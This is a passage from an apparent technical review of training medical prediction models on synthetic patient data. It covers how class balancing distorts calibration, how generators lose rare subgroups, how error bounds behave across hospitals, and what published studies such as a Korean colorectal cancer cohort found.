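Nano Banana's X-rays had watermarks and showed too much of the body. Cropping them raised the AUC on the Chest X-Ray dataset from 0.643 to 0.792. For pneumonia and kidney stones, the network trained on synthetic images was better calibrated than its counterpart, but on other tasks, networks trained on synthetic images tended to overestimate risk.

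These results are better than most. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. Networks trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than those trained on real ones, and the median change in the Dice coefficient was −10.2%.

Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped, but not by much. The median gain was 4.0% for AUC, 4.3% for accuracy and 1.2% for the Dice coefficient. These figures do not isolate the effect of pre-training. Newer diffusion models might do better, since about three quarters of the studies used GANs. But the typical gain could also be smaller than these medians, because Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias, and researchers may be less likely to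 publish a study in which synthetic images made no difference.

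## How synthetic data redistributes errors between patients

Synthetic data can raise a network's average accuracy while making its predictions worse for some patients. One of CovidDeep's networks gained 10.6 points of accuracy from pre-training but misclassified more people with symptoms. This can happen if the synthetic data contains too many patients with the disease, if it leaves out an unusual group, or if fine-tuning fails to remove an error learned in pre-training.

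### Training on too many cases

If only 5% of patients have a disease, a network can be 95% accurate by classifying everyone as healthy. Developers often try to prevent this by balancing the training data, so that half of the records are cases. A generator makes this easy because it can produce as many artificial cases as they want. But a network trained on balanced data predicts risks that are too high for the clinic, because the disease is much more common in the training data than among real patients.

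Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. If π is the share of patients who have the disease, then for a patient with features x,

P(sick | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | sick) / P(x | healthy)] · [π / (1 − π)]

The left side is the odds of disease. The first factor on the right is how much more common these features are among sick patients than among healthy ones. If balancing changes only the number of sick patients and not their features, this factor stays the same, so

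odds in the clinic = odds learned · [π_clinic / (1 − π_clinic)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

If half the patients in the training data have the disease, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of the clinic's patients have it, there are 19 healthy patients for every sick one, rather than one. The same score then means odds of 4 to 19, so the real risk is 4/23, or about 17%.

A score of 50% from this network corresponds to a real risk of 5%, and a doctor who wants to act at a real risk of 10% would need a threshold of 68%. Checking the AUC would not reveal this mismatch, because correcting the scores leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

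An unrepresentative real cohort causes the same problem. In CovidDeep, 34 of the 52 people in the training set were infected. Even if the network were perfectly calibrated for that mix, a score of 80% would mean about a 10% risk of infection in a clinic where 5% of patients are infected.

### What balancing does to calibration

Most research on balancing has studied simpler methods than a fitted generator, such as copying cases, discarding healthy patients, and SMOTE, which places new cases between existing ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 empirical studies from this field, none of which reported calibration. In the paper's own benchmark, random forests and boosted trees had a lower, and therefore better, Brier score without balancing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted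 as 1 or 0.

Balancing can still help weak models. Intharah and colleagues cite a comparison on 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. They found no such gain for random forests or boosted trees.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of model trained with and without balancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing did not systematically improve the AUC, and it typically worsened the Brier score, raising it by 0.029 to 0.080.

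Their results also provide a check on the odds correction. The correction subtracts a constant from the logit, so a balanced model should have a calibration intercept α of −ln((1 − π)/π), where π is the real frequency of the outcome. The table compares this prediction with the measured values. Without balancing, α was between −0.20 and 0.07 on all four tasks.

| Task and model | Frequency of outcome | Brier score, original → SMOTE | Predicted α | α after copying cases | α after SMOTE |
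|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | 0.027 → 0.043 | −3.18 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.089 → 0.198 | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 0.098 → 0.160 | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Raised ketones, TabPFN | 21.6% | 0.140 → 0.158 | −1.29 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The prediction is almost exact for logistic regression. It also works for XGBoost and roughly for the neural network after copying, but less well after SMOTE. It did not hold at all for TabPFN. TabPFN's α stayed near zero after SMOTE, but its calibration slope fell from 0.96 to 0.48, so its predictions became far too extreme. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues improved TabPFN's calibration by copying records, but they copied both healthy patients and cases, which keeps the outcome about as frequent.

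An ovarian tumour study shows how balancing the training data moves errors from one group of patients to another. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested logistic regression on 674 women, 140 of whom had a malignant tumour. With a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data missed about 97 of the cancers and wrongly flagged about 21 women. After balancing, the models missed about 35 to 43 cancers but wrongly flagged about 117 to 139 women. That may be an improvement, but lowering the original model's threshold to 19% gave similar results.

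None of these experiments pre-trained a network on balanced data and then fine-tuned it on real patients. Fine-tuning on a group of patients in which the disease is as common as in the clinic should undo some of the shift, so the damage may be smaller than in these experiments.

### Repairing the predicted risks

A developer who knows how common the disease is in the clinic can apply the odds correction directly. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues did this in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* for models trained after copying or discarding patient records. The correction generally improved calibration and did not change the AUC.

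The correction is less reliable for synthetic cases. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied it to boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. The average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency did not improve (0.090 before and 0.096 after). Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the features of the cases as well as their number, which changes P(x | sick). A fitted generator also changes P(x | sick), so the correction could fail after synthetic pre-training too.

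Recalibration on real patients does not need that assumption. A common method, Platt scaling, fits the calibration equation from the first section to held-out patients and uses it to adjust the predictions. In Liu's tests on random forests and boosted trees, SMOTE raised the average calibration gap from 0.052 to 0.061, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.021. But Platt scaling also lowered the AUC from 0.867 to 0.848, slightly below the 0.850 of models trained without SMOTE.

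Part of this loss came from setting aside 30% of the training data for recalibration. A hospital with 50 patients would have to set aside 15. If 5% of its patients have the disease, there is a 46% chance that those 15 include no cases.

Adjusting only the average predicted risk takes less data but corrects less. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested this in 18 simulated scenarios in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. The adjustment corrected the average but not the calibration slope, so predictions that had been too extreme stayed too extreme. Even after recalibration, models trained on balanced data were rarely better calibrated than those trained on the original data, with a few exceptions for random forests and support vector machines.

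Recalibration may also do no more than undo the harm from balancing the training data. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* tested a stroke model at a second hospital, where its Brier score was worse with SMOTE (0.180) than without it (0.122). Recalibrating the SMOTE model on the second hospital's outcomes improved its score to 0.123.

### Subgroups that the generator loses

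Suppose a hospital has 50 patients, three of them with a rare form of the disease. A blood marker is around 10 in the common form and around 30 in the rare one, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. A single normal distribution fitted to all 50 has a mean of 11.2 and a standard deviation of about 5.2.

The generator has blended the two forms. If the hospital draws 100,000 artificial patients from this distribution, only about 200 will have a marker between 26 and 34, the usual range for the rare form, when there should be about 5,700. Another 17,000 or so will have a marker between 16 and 24, where there are almost no real patients.

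A mixture model could give the rare form its own component, but three patients are too few to estimate how its features vary together. A kernel estimate would keep the proportion of patients with the rare form right, but all of the roughly 6,000 artificial ones would be variations on the same three people. The random forest that labels the artificial patients could add further errors, because it has only three examples of the rare form to learn from.

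Overall accuracy can rise even when pre-training makes a network much less accurate for patients with a rare form of a disease. If 6% of patients have the rare form, and pre-training lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% for them but raises it from 80% to 85% for patients with the common form, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 82.3%.

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, propose measuring this separately for each group k:

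loss_k = performance on group k after training on real data − performance on group k after training on synthetic data

Synthetic data has a disparate impact if the loss differs between groups by more than some tolerance. Losses are expected to be larger in groups that are small or varied, or whose features are related in ways too complex for the generator to capture. Fitting a separate generator to each group prevents the groups from being blended, but it leaves each generator with less data and would not work for a group of three patients.

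It is hard to predict which groups a generator will misrepresent, because even a large group can be under-represented and changing the generator can change which patients are missing. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compared three GANs fitted to MIMIC-III, an American intensive-care database. White patients who survived are a large group in this database, but CTGAN produced far too few of them, especially older women. HealthGAN produced almost the right number, and MedGAN produced enough or too many.

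Under-represented groups also face a greater privacy risk because overfitting by generators disproportionately affects them, according to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026). A generator may therefore produce too few synthetic patients from a group and still copy the group's real patients too closely.

Adding synthetic patients from small groups doesn't necessarily improve predictions for those groups. *SynthCraft* (Callender, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2,924 people in an American health survey to predict who had had a heart attack. The researchers added synthetic people until every ethnic group was the same size. This lowered the AUC both overall and within ethnic groups, with every generator they tried. The generators' only information about the smaller groups came from the same survey.

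### When fine-tuning removes an error

Fine-tuning corrects errors that affect many of the real patients faster than errors that affect only a few. In the early-stopping formula, a fraction (1 − ηh)^t of an error remains after t steps of size η, and the curvature h is smaller for errors that affect fewer patients.

Training averages the error over all patients. If a weight that affects everyone has curvature h = 1, a similar weight that affects only three patients in 50 has h = 0.06. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, 20 steps of fine-tuning remove 88% of the shared error but only 11% of the rare group's error. Removing 88% of the rare group's error would take about 350 steps, by which time the network might have overfitted the other patients. If the real data contains nobody from the rare group, h is zero and the error stays.

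Real networks share weights between groups, so fine-tuning on common patients also changes predictions for rare ones, which can improve or worsen them. But the calculation suggests that fine-tuning can correct a wrong overall disease frequency fairly quickly, while errors in small groups tend to persist. An error also present in the real training data, such as a chance pattern that the random forest reproduced in its labels, may not shrink at all.

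Most experiments on whether biases from pre-training persist after fine-tuning have used photographs, and none of those below used synthetic patients. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that these biases tended to remain even when the fine-tuning data did not contain them. The amount of fine-tuning data seems to matter. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023), two image networks kept their gender biases after fine-tuning on COCO, a collection of photographs, but did not always keep them after fine-tuning on the much larger Open Images.

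The content of the fine-tuning data can matter more than its size. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found that networks inherited biases from pre-training, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with little loss of performance. These biases came from misleading associations with a sensitive attribute, such as gender, or from too few examples of one group. A hospital can make such changes only if it has enough real patients from the affected group to choose from.

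Fine-tuning can introduce bias even when pre-training included a fairness constraint. *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency* (2024) found this in small networks pre-trained on 60% of a census income dataset and fine-tuned on the rest. Developers therefore have to check for bias between subgroups again after fine-tuning.

### When targeted synthetic data narrows the gaps

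Several studies found that synthetic data can help under-represented patients. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* identified groups for which a classifier did markedly worse, then added synthetic patients from those groups to the real data, which made the classifier fairer. Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025) also report improvements from synthetic health data in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*.

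In the chest X-ray study by Moroianu and colleagues, pre-training on a demographically balanced synthetic set improved performance for seven of eight groups defined by sex and race or ethnicity when the models were tested on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the generator's training data. For the eighth group, Asian women, there was no significant difference. On the Californian data, performance improved for all eight groups.

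The network performed better for almost everyone, but it did not become fairer by every measure. At the home hospital, the overall fairness gap between groups stayed at 0.149. The gap in underdiagnosis (missed disease) fell from 0.260 to 0.210, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

These results do not contradict those from *SynthCraft*, because the generators were based on very different amounts of information. Moroianu and colleagues' generator and Ibrahim and colleagues' generator were each trained on tens of thousands of real scans. In the latter study, balanced synthetic CT images did better than matched ones.

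Synthetic data targeted at one group of patients is most likely to help when the generator has learned from many patients in that group, or when the group resembles other patients in the ways that matter for the diagnosis. A developer with three patients from the group and no outside data can't test that resemblance and has to assume it.

### Reporting errors so that a shift is visible

To find out whether pre-training moved errors between patients, a developer should compare the network with one trained only on real data, using the same test patients. Comparing the two networks' sensitivity and specificity shows whether predictions improved for one class but got worse for the other. It also helps to count the patients whose predictions changed. If pre-training corrects 20 predictions and spoils 10, accuracy reflects only the net gain of 10.

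Developers should make the same comparison for each important subgroup, and report the network's calibration and the number of patients in each. They should choose the subgroups before they see the results, since some group will usually look better or worse by chance. They should also give confidence intervals. If a network correctly classifies all three test patients with a rare form of a disease, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that form still extends down to 29%.

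Some studies are too small to show how synthetic data redistributes errors between patients. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, a study of Aboriginal women's mental health around childbirth, used synthetic data and tested its models on real records. It reports that the sample was too small for a robust analysis by age, geography or language group.

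Finally, developers should report results at the threshold doctors will actually use. Net benefit combines both kinds of error at a threshold t:

net benefit = [TP − FP · t / (1 − t)] / N

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients. At t = 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive. If the first section's example of 100 patients used this threshold, its 16 true positives and 8 false positives would give a net benefit of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for treating everyone and zero for treating nobody.

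In the ovarian tumour study, all the models had an AUC of about 0.79 to 0.80, with or without balancing. But at thresholds of 30% or higher, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so using them to select women for treatment would have been worse than treating nobody.

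## Performance on patients from another hospital

A network can work well for every group of patients at the hospital that developed it and still do badly at another hospital. With synthetic pre-training, the artificial patients may differ from the first hospital's patients, who may in turn differ from patients elsewhere.

### How much the error can grow

Let S be the distribution of the synthetic records, C the population that the development cohort came from, and T the target population. Each covers features and outcomes together. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in the probability of any event A:

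TV(P, Q) = max_A | P(A) − Q(A) |

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. One possible event is that the network misclassifies a patient, so the error rates in two populations can't differ by more than the distance between them. Going from S to T by way of C gives

error on T ≤ error on S + TV(S, C) + TV(C, T)

Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of new synthetic records, and that TV(S, C) is 0.10 and TV(C, T) is 0.20. Its error rate on target patients could then be as high as 35%. This is a worst case, in which the network fails on exactly those patients who are more common in the target population. If the populations differ only in ways that don't affect the diagnosis, the error rate may hardly change.

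A perfect generator would reduce TV(S, C) to zero, but the limit would still be 25%. Drawing more synthetic records would change neither distance, because both are distances between whole distributions. In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, models trained on synthetic patients predicted kidney disease slightly worse than those trained on real ones, and adding synthetic patients to the real data made almost no difference.

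The distance between S and C can be large even when the generator has the right form. According to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), learning a normal distribution with d features to within a total variation distance ε takes on the order of d²/ε² records. For 10 features and a distance of 0.10, that is roughly 10,000 patients. CovidDeep had 194 features, which would take nearly 4 million patients for the same distance, and its training set had 52 people.

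A developer can remove this distance from the error limit by testing the network on held-out real patients. If the network misclassifies 8% of the population behind the development cohort, its error rate in the target population is at most 8% + 20% = 28%, however poor the generator was. The 20% is TV(C, T), which the developer can't estimate from one hospital's data. PFNs have the same problem, because their guarantee covers only the average over synthetic tables.

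### Ben-David's bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separate differences in patients' features from differences in how those features relate to the outcome. If S is the data used for training, f_S(x) is the probability of the outcome for features x in S, and f_T(x) is the same for T, their first bound is

error on T ≤ error on S + d₁(S, T) + average of | f_S(x) − f_T(x) |

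Here d₁ compares only the features, and the average is over S or T, whichever gives the smaller value. In TUTOR, f_S is the random forest that labels the artificial patients. If the features fully determined the diagnosis and the forest was wrong for 8% of target patients, its mistakes would add at most 8 percentage points.

Ben-David and colleagues define d₁ as twice the total variation distance. If the whole distance of 0.30 in the example came from features, their formula would give a limit of 65% instead of 35%. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, states the bound using the total variation distance itself, which gives 35%.

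The total variation distance has a practical drawback, because no one can estimate it accurately from a limited number of records without assumptions about the distributions. It also counts differences that no plausible classifier would respond to. Ben-David and colleagues therefore derive another bound:

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

This d covers only the sets of patients on which two classifiers of the chosen type could disagree. Developers can estimate it from records without outcomes. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier of that type could have. If identical records went with opposite outcomes at two hospitals for 30% of patients, every classifier would be wrong about those patients at one hospital or the other, so λ would be at least 0.30.

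*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires some target patients with known outcomes. Matching the features of two populations is therefore not enough to show that a network will transfer.

Estimating d also adds a term for sampling error to the bound. For a linear classifier on the influenza questionnaire's 26 features, with 96 patients from each population and 95% confidence, this term is about 6.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1.3 million patients from each population. These bounds help explain why a network might fail, but a small hospital can't use them to guarantee that one will work.

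### The Korean colorectal cancer study

The most direct test at another hospital is the Korean study mentioned earlier, *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data* (Jang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). It used boosted trees (XGBoost and LightGBM) instead of neural networks to predict whether patients would survive for seven years after a colorectal cancer diagnosis.

Jang and colleagues used publicly available synthetic data from Korea's National Cancer Data Center. A time-series GAN had generated it from records at three large institutions (the National Cancer Center and two in Seoul hospitals' networks). Removing incomplete and ineligible records left 30,683 synthetic patients. The real data came from 2,170 patients who had surgery at Chonnam National University Hwasun Hospital, which had not contributed to the synthetic data.

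The two groups were very different:

| | Synthetic patients | Hwasun patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died within seven years | 6.3% | 19.9% |
| Median age | 63 | 67 |
| Stage III cancer | 22.8% | 36.4% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 55.6% | 97.2% |
| Cancer had invaded nerves | 0.7% | 29.4% |
| No chemotherapy after surgery | 74.8% | 27.1% |

Based on the chemotherapy categories alone, the total variation distance between the two groups is at least 0.49. Under the bound, the error rate at Hwasun could therefore exceed the rate on synthetic patients by 49 percentage points or more.

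It is unclear how much of this distance came from the generator and how much from real differences between hospitals. Jang and colleagues note that generators often under-represent rare or clinically important features, which could explain why so few synthetic patients had nerve invasion. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same models on the three institutions' real records.

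Jang and colleagues used the 12 variables that both datasets contained. They sorted the Hwasun patients by year of diagnosis, then used 1,386 for training, 409 for validation and 375 for testing. They compared three main kinds of model:

- hospital-only models, trained on the Hwasun training patients;
- unadjusted models, trained on synthetic patients;
- fine-tuned models, which kept the trees learned from synthetic patients and added new ones trained on the Hwasun training patients.

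Each kind of model was trained with two algorithms, two tuning objectives and three ways of handling the shortage of deaths, giving 12 comparisons with the hospital-only models. The three ways were leaving the data as it was, discarding survivors at random (undersampling), and using a variant of SMOTE that also removes ambiguous records.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the same as sensitivity. Guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.20 here, which is the frequency of the outcome. The table averages the results over the two algorithms and two objectives. Lower Brier scores are better.

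| Training data | AUPRC, hospital-only | AUPRC, unadjusted | AUPRC, fine-tuned | Brier, hospital-only | Brier, unadjusted | Brier, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 0.439 | 0.312 | 0.444 | 0.155 | 0.169 | 0.147 |
| Undersampled | 0.375 | 0.378 | 0.507 | 0.201 | 0.207 | 0.162 |
| SMOTE variant | 0.443 | 0.353 | 0.447 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.160 |

The unadjusted models had a lower AUPRC than the hospital-only models in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and three of those 10 differences were statistically significant. Neither of the two gains was significant. Training on 30,683 synthetic patients was therefore generally less useful than training on 1,386 real patients from the hospital where the models were tested.

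The fine-tuned models had a higher AUPRC than the hospital-only models in eight comparisons and a better Brier score in 11. Four of the AUPRC gains and eight of the Brier gains were significant. The largest AUPRC gain was from 0.388 to 0.539 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.052 to 0.239). The interval is wide because probably only about 75 of the 375 test patients died.

All four significant AUPRC gains came from undersampled data. Undersampling would have left only about 550 of the 1,386 training patients, and it made the hospital-only models much worse. Pre-training may therefore have helped mainly by making up for data the researchers had discarded. Without resampling, the average gain was only 0.005.

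But that may not be the whole explanation, because all four fine-tuned models with undersampling also beat the best hospital-only model of any kind, which had an AUPRC of 0.466. Jang and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

Much of the improvement in Brier scores also came from correcting the effects of resampling. If one in five test patients died, predicting a 20% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.16. The resampled hospital-only models scored worse than that, and fine-tuning brought the scores back to about 0.16. The best score, 0.137, came from a fine-tuned model without resampling, but its hospital-only counterpart was almost as good at 0.139.

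A hospital also would not normally limit itself to 12 variables. Hwasun's dataset had 48, and Jang and colleagues say their results do not show an advantage over a local model that uses all of them.

### Whether this is external validation

The title of the Korean study describes it as external validation, which is fair for the unadjusted models because their trees came entirely from synthetic records based on other institutions. However, Jang and colleagues used Hwasun's validation patients to choose thresholds and calibrate probabilities, so even these models may have benefited from data from Hwasun.

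The final training step for the fine-tuned models used 1,386 Hwasun patients. The test patients were diagnosed later at the same hospital, so this was temporal validation. It doesn't show how well the same models would work at a fifth institution.

Another hospital could instead take the model pre-trained on synthetic data and fine-tune it on its own patients. In that case, the Korean study is a test of this procedure at one site. To find out whether it generally works, researchers would need to repeat it at several hospitals and compare the resulting model each time with one trained only on local data.

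Synthetic pre-training can sometimes improve performance at outside hospitals without local fine-tuning, as it did for Moroianu and colleagues' chest X-ray networks.

### When pre-training makes a model worse

Negative transfer means that training on other data harms performance on the target task. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Adversarial Multi-Source Transfer Learning in Healthcare*, identify large differences between the source and target tasks as a major cause.

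*Can we Improve Prediction of Psychotherapy Outcomes Through Pretraining With Simulated Data?* (Jacobs, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026) used records from 463 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder at a Berlin clinic. It simulated patients from normal distributions, using averages, standard deviations and correlations from published studies, rather than fitting a generator only to the clinic's own patients.

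One study trained some trees of a random forest on simulated patients and the others on real ones, then averaged the predictions. Unlike a pre-trained network that is then fine-tuned, the trees trained on simulated patients did not change afterwards. The study repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data and measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

The best forest with simulated data scored 0.549 at predicting whether patients would respond to therapy, compared with 0.526 without it. The difference was not significant, and both scores were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

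The next task was to predict remission. A systematic search found only seven studies with usable statistics, which covered five features. One version of the synthetic data included only these five features, while the other included all of them, with the rest simulated using the clinic's own training data.

| Simulated features | Share of trees trained on simulated patients | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
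|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Five | One sixth | 0.637 | 0.695 | 0.581 | 0.694 |
| Five | Half | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.448 | 0.741 |
| All | One sixth | 0.628 | 0.706 | 0.787 | 0.470 |
| All | Half | 0.517 | 0.699 | 0.984 | 0.050 |

Adding simulated patients made every version of the forest worse, and giving them more weight made it worse still. With five features, the AUC fell from 0.709 to 0.637, so the forest ranked patients less well. With all features, the AUC barely changed, but the forest predicted remission for almost everyone. A different threshold would probably have recovered most of the performance lost with all features.

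Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the simulation was too simple and based on too few studies. Outside information therefore helps only if it is detailed and accurate enough for the task.

Synthetic data can also fail to help because it is too easy. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) examines injury recognition in 362 photographs of actors and medical manikins. The researchers enlarged each class to 2,000 training images, using either image generators or AugMix, which applies ordinary distortions to real photographs. No generator consistently beat AugMix over the five tasks. Some generators copied training images, and others produced clean, typical injuries that were easier to classify than the real photographs. The researchers mixed the synthetic images with real ones instead of pre-training on them, but a network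 pre-trained on the same images would have been trained on the same easy cases.

De Bois and colleagues tried to prevent negative transfer when predicting blood glucose from several datasets, including one from ten simulated patients with diabetes. They added a classifier trained to identify the source of each record, and trained the main network to make that identification harder, which encouraged it to use patterns the sources had in common. The method improved on ordinary transfer, especially between different datasets, but it can't correct a relation that is wrong in all the sources.

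### When imperfect data still lowers the error

Training data can be useful without exactly matching the target population. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) studied surrogate data in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*. Surrogate data is any cheaper substitute for target data, such as records from another hospital or the output of a generator. They found that it usually lowers the error if it is given the right weight in training.

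Their simplest example is estimating the averages of d measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. There are n real patients and m surrogate ones, and Δ² is the squared distance between the true averages of the two groups. If every record counts equally, the expected squared error is

(m / (n + m))² · Δ² + d / (n + m)

The second term falls as m grows, but the first rises until the estimate is no better than one from surrogate data alone. If the surrogate data instead has a total weight α and the real data 1 − α, the error is

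α² · Δ² + d · [α²/m + (1 − α)²/n]

The best weight is

α = (d/n) / (Δ² + d/m + d/n)

Suppose a hospital has 50 patients and 10 measurements, and each surrogate average is off by 0.2 standard deviations, so that Δ² = 0.4.

| Surrogate records | Error with equal weights | Best total weight for surrogate data | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | – | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 13% | 0.175 |
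| 50 | 0.200 | 25% | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 0.372 | 33% | 0.134 |
| 10,000 | 0.397 | 33% | 0.133 |

With equal weights, 10,000 surrogate records almost double the error, but with the best weight they reduce it by a third. Even if every average were off by one standard deviation, 1,000 surrogate records with a weight of 2% would lower the error slightly, from 0.200 to 0.196.

This is a form of Stein's paradox, a result in statistics about estimating several averages at once. Pulling the estimates toward an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces their total expected error. With at least three averages, the right amount can be estimated from the same data. For other models, Jain and colleagues choose α with validation data, but a hospital with 50 patients could do this only roughly.

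They also tested the method on predicting cancer progression from 500 genes, with 3,580 women as the target patients and 3,640 men as the surrogate data. Their formula for how the error depends on α fit the results well.

The theory assumes that the surrogate records are independent of the real ones, so it does not cover samples from a generator fitted to the same patients.

The theory also assumes that the real patients come from the target population. If they come from a different hospital, the best α for them may be wrong for the target. Shidani and colleagues analysed this case. With a weight λ on synthetic data, their bound on the target error includes

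λ · distance(S, T) + (1 − λ) · distance(C, T)

A larger λ is therefore better when the synthetic data is closer to the target population than the real training data is. They tested this on brain scans from two research organisations, using one as the source of real training data and the other as the target. A generator trained on the target organisation's scans improved performance considerably. When they made its images noisier, adding more real scans from the source organisation could work better than adding the synthetic ones. Their limit of about two synthetic records per real one also applies, because more synthetic data can do harm when the populations differ a lot.

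A small hospital could benefit in the same way if the target hospital released synthetic records of its own patients.

### Training generators on their own output

In model collapse, generative models get worse as developers train each new one on synthetic data from earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes three kinds of error that accumulate. A limited sample misses some cases, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model.

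Rare groups are especially likely to disappear from synthetic data. Suppose one of a hospital's 50 patients has a rare disease. Even if a generator reproduces the frequencies exactly, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 artificial patients the hospital draws from it has the disease. If the hospital then fits a new generator to each set of 50 and draws the next set from it, the chance that the disease has disappeared by the sixth set is about three in four. The disease can't return after that without new real data.

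The loss can be hard to notice. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real images and output from the previous round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

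All three kinds of error can occur in ordinary synthetic pre-training, but they don't build up because there is only one round. Drawing 100,000 artificial patients instead of 50 also makes it very unlikely that a group the generator has learned will disappear by chance.

Collapse could become a problem if developers fitted new generators to public synthetic records, such as the Korean ones, and released the output for others to use. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) says the outcome depends on the quality of the first generator, the share of real data that developers keep and the size of the training sets. Researchers disagree about how much keeping real data helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persisted even when researchers mixed real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data from every round only delays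 collapse.

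## How a mismatch stays hidden, and the tests that reveal it

A hospital with few patients can rarely measure how much those patients differ from the target population. Most of the checks it can run compare synthetic records with the patients it already has, so a network can pass them all and still fail on patients elsewhere.

### What fidelity scores compare

A fidelity score measures how closely synthetic records resemble the real records they were generated from. In the error bound of the previous section, it reflects the distance from S to C but not the distance from C to T. If everyone in the development cohort is over 60, a generator scores best when all its synthetic patients are over 60 too, even if the hospital plans to use the network on younger adults.

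Fidelity scores can also conflict on the development cohort. *Modeling of longitudinal immune profiles reveals distinct immunogenic signatures* (Korosec, Conway and colleagues, 2026) compared several generators on data from 91 people in the Toronto area, 68 of whom had HIV. All had received COVID-19 vaccinations, and the data included 63 measures of their immune response.

The researchers first compared the real and synthetic distributions of each measure separately. A Gaussian mixture came closest on average, and SMOTE did worst. They then trained random forests on the synthetic data and checked which measures the forests relied on. SMOTE matched the real data best on this test, while the mixture made several antibody measures look too important. A generator can reproduce the distribution of every measure and still get the relations between them wrong, and prediction depends on those relations.

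A very high score for similarity between the synthetic and real datasets can be a bad sign. Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, point out that a generator that returned the real dataset unchanged would do best on any such score. They recommend also using scores that compare the underlying distributions, such as the performance of a model trained on the synthetic data.

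### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

Korosec and colleagues ran this kind of test too. They divided the 91 people into five parts and held out one part at a time. They fitted one Gaussian mixture to the people with HIV in the other four parts and another to those without, then sampled about ten times as many artificial people as real ones. They trained a random forest on the artificial people alone and tested it on the held-out real people.

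The forest had an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.996 for a forest trained on data from real people. Its accuracy was 92.8% versus 94.5%, a difference of one or two people in 91. The mixtures therefore kept nearly all the information the forest needed to tell the two groups apart.

But the test participants came from the same cohort, which consisted mostly of older men. Korosec and colleagues also mention vaccine type and timing as possible confounders. If the two groups had received different vaccines, for example, both forests could have learned to recognise the vaccine and still scored well. Both might fail on younger women vaccinated on another schedule. The small gap between 0.991 and 0.996 would not reveal this, because both models depend on the same 91 people.

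### Leakage through the generator

Test patients can influence a network even if it never trains on their records. Suppose a developer fits a kernel density to 50 patients, draws 100,000 artificial ones, and only then sets aside ten real patients for testing. About 20,000 of the artificial patients will be slight variations on those ten. If the generator also copied their outcomes, a network pre-trained on the artificial patients has in effect been trained on the test patients' outcomes.

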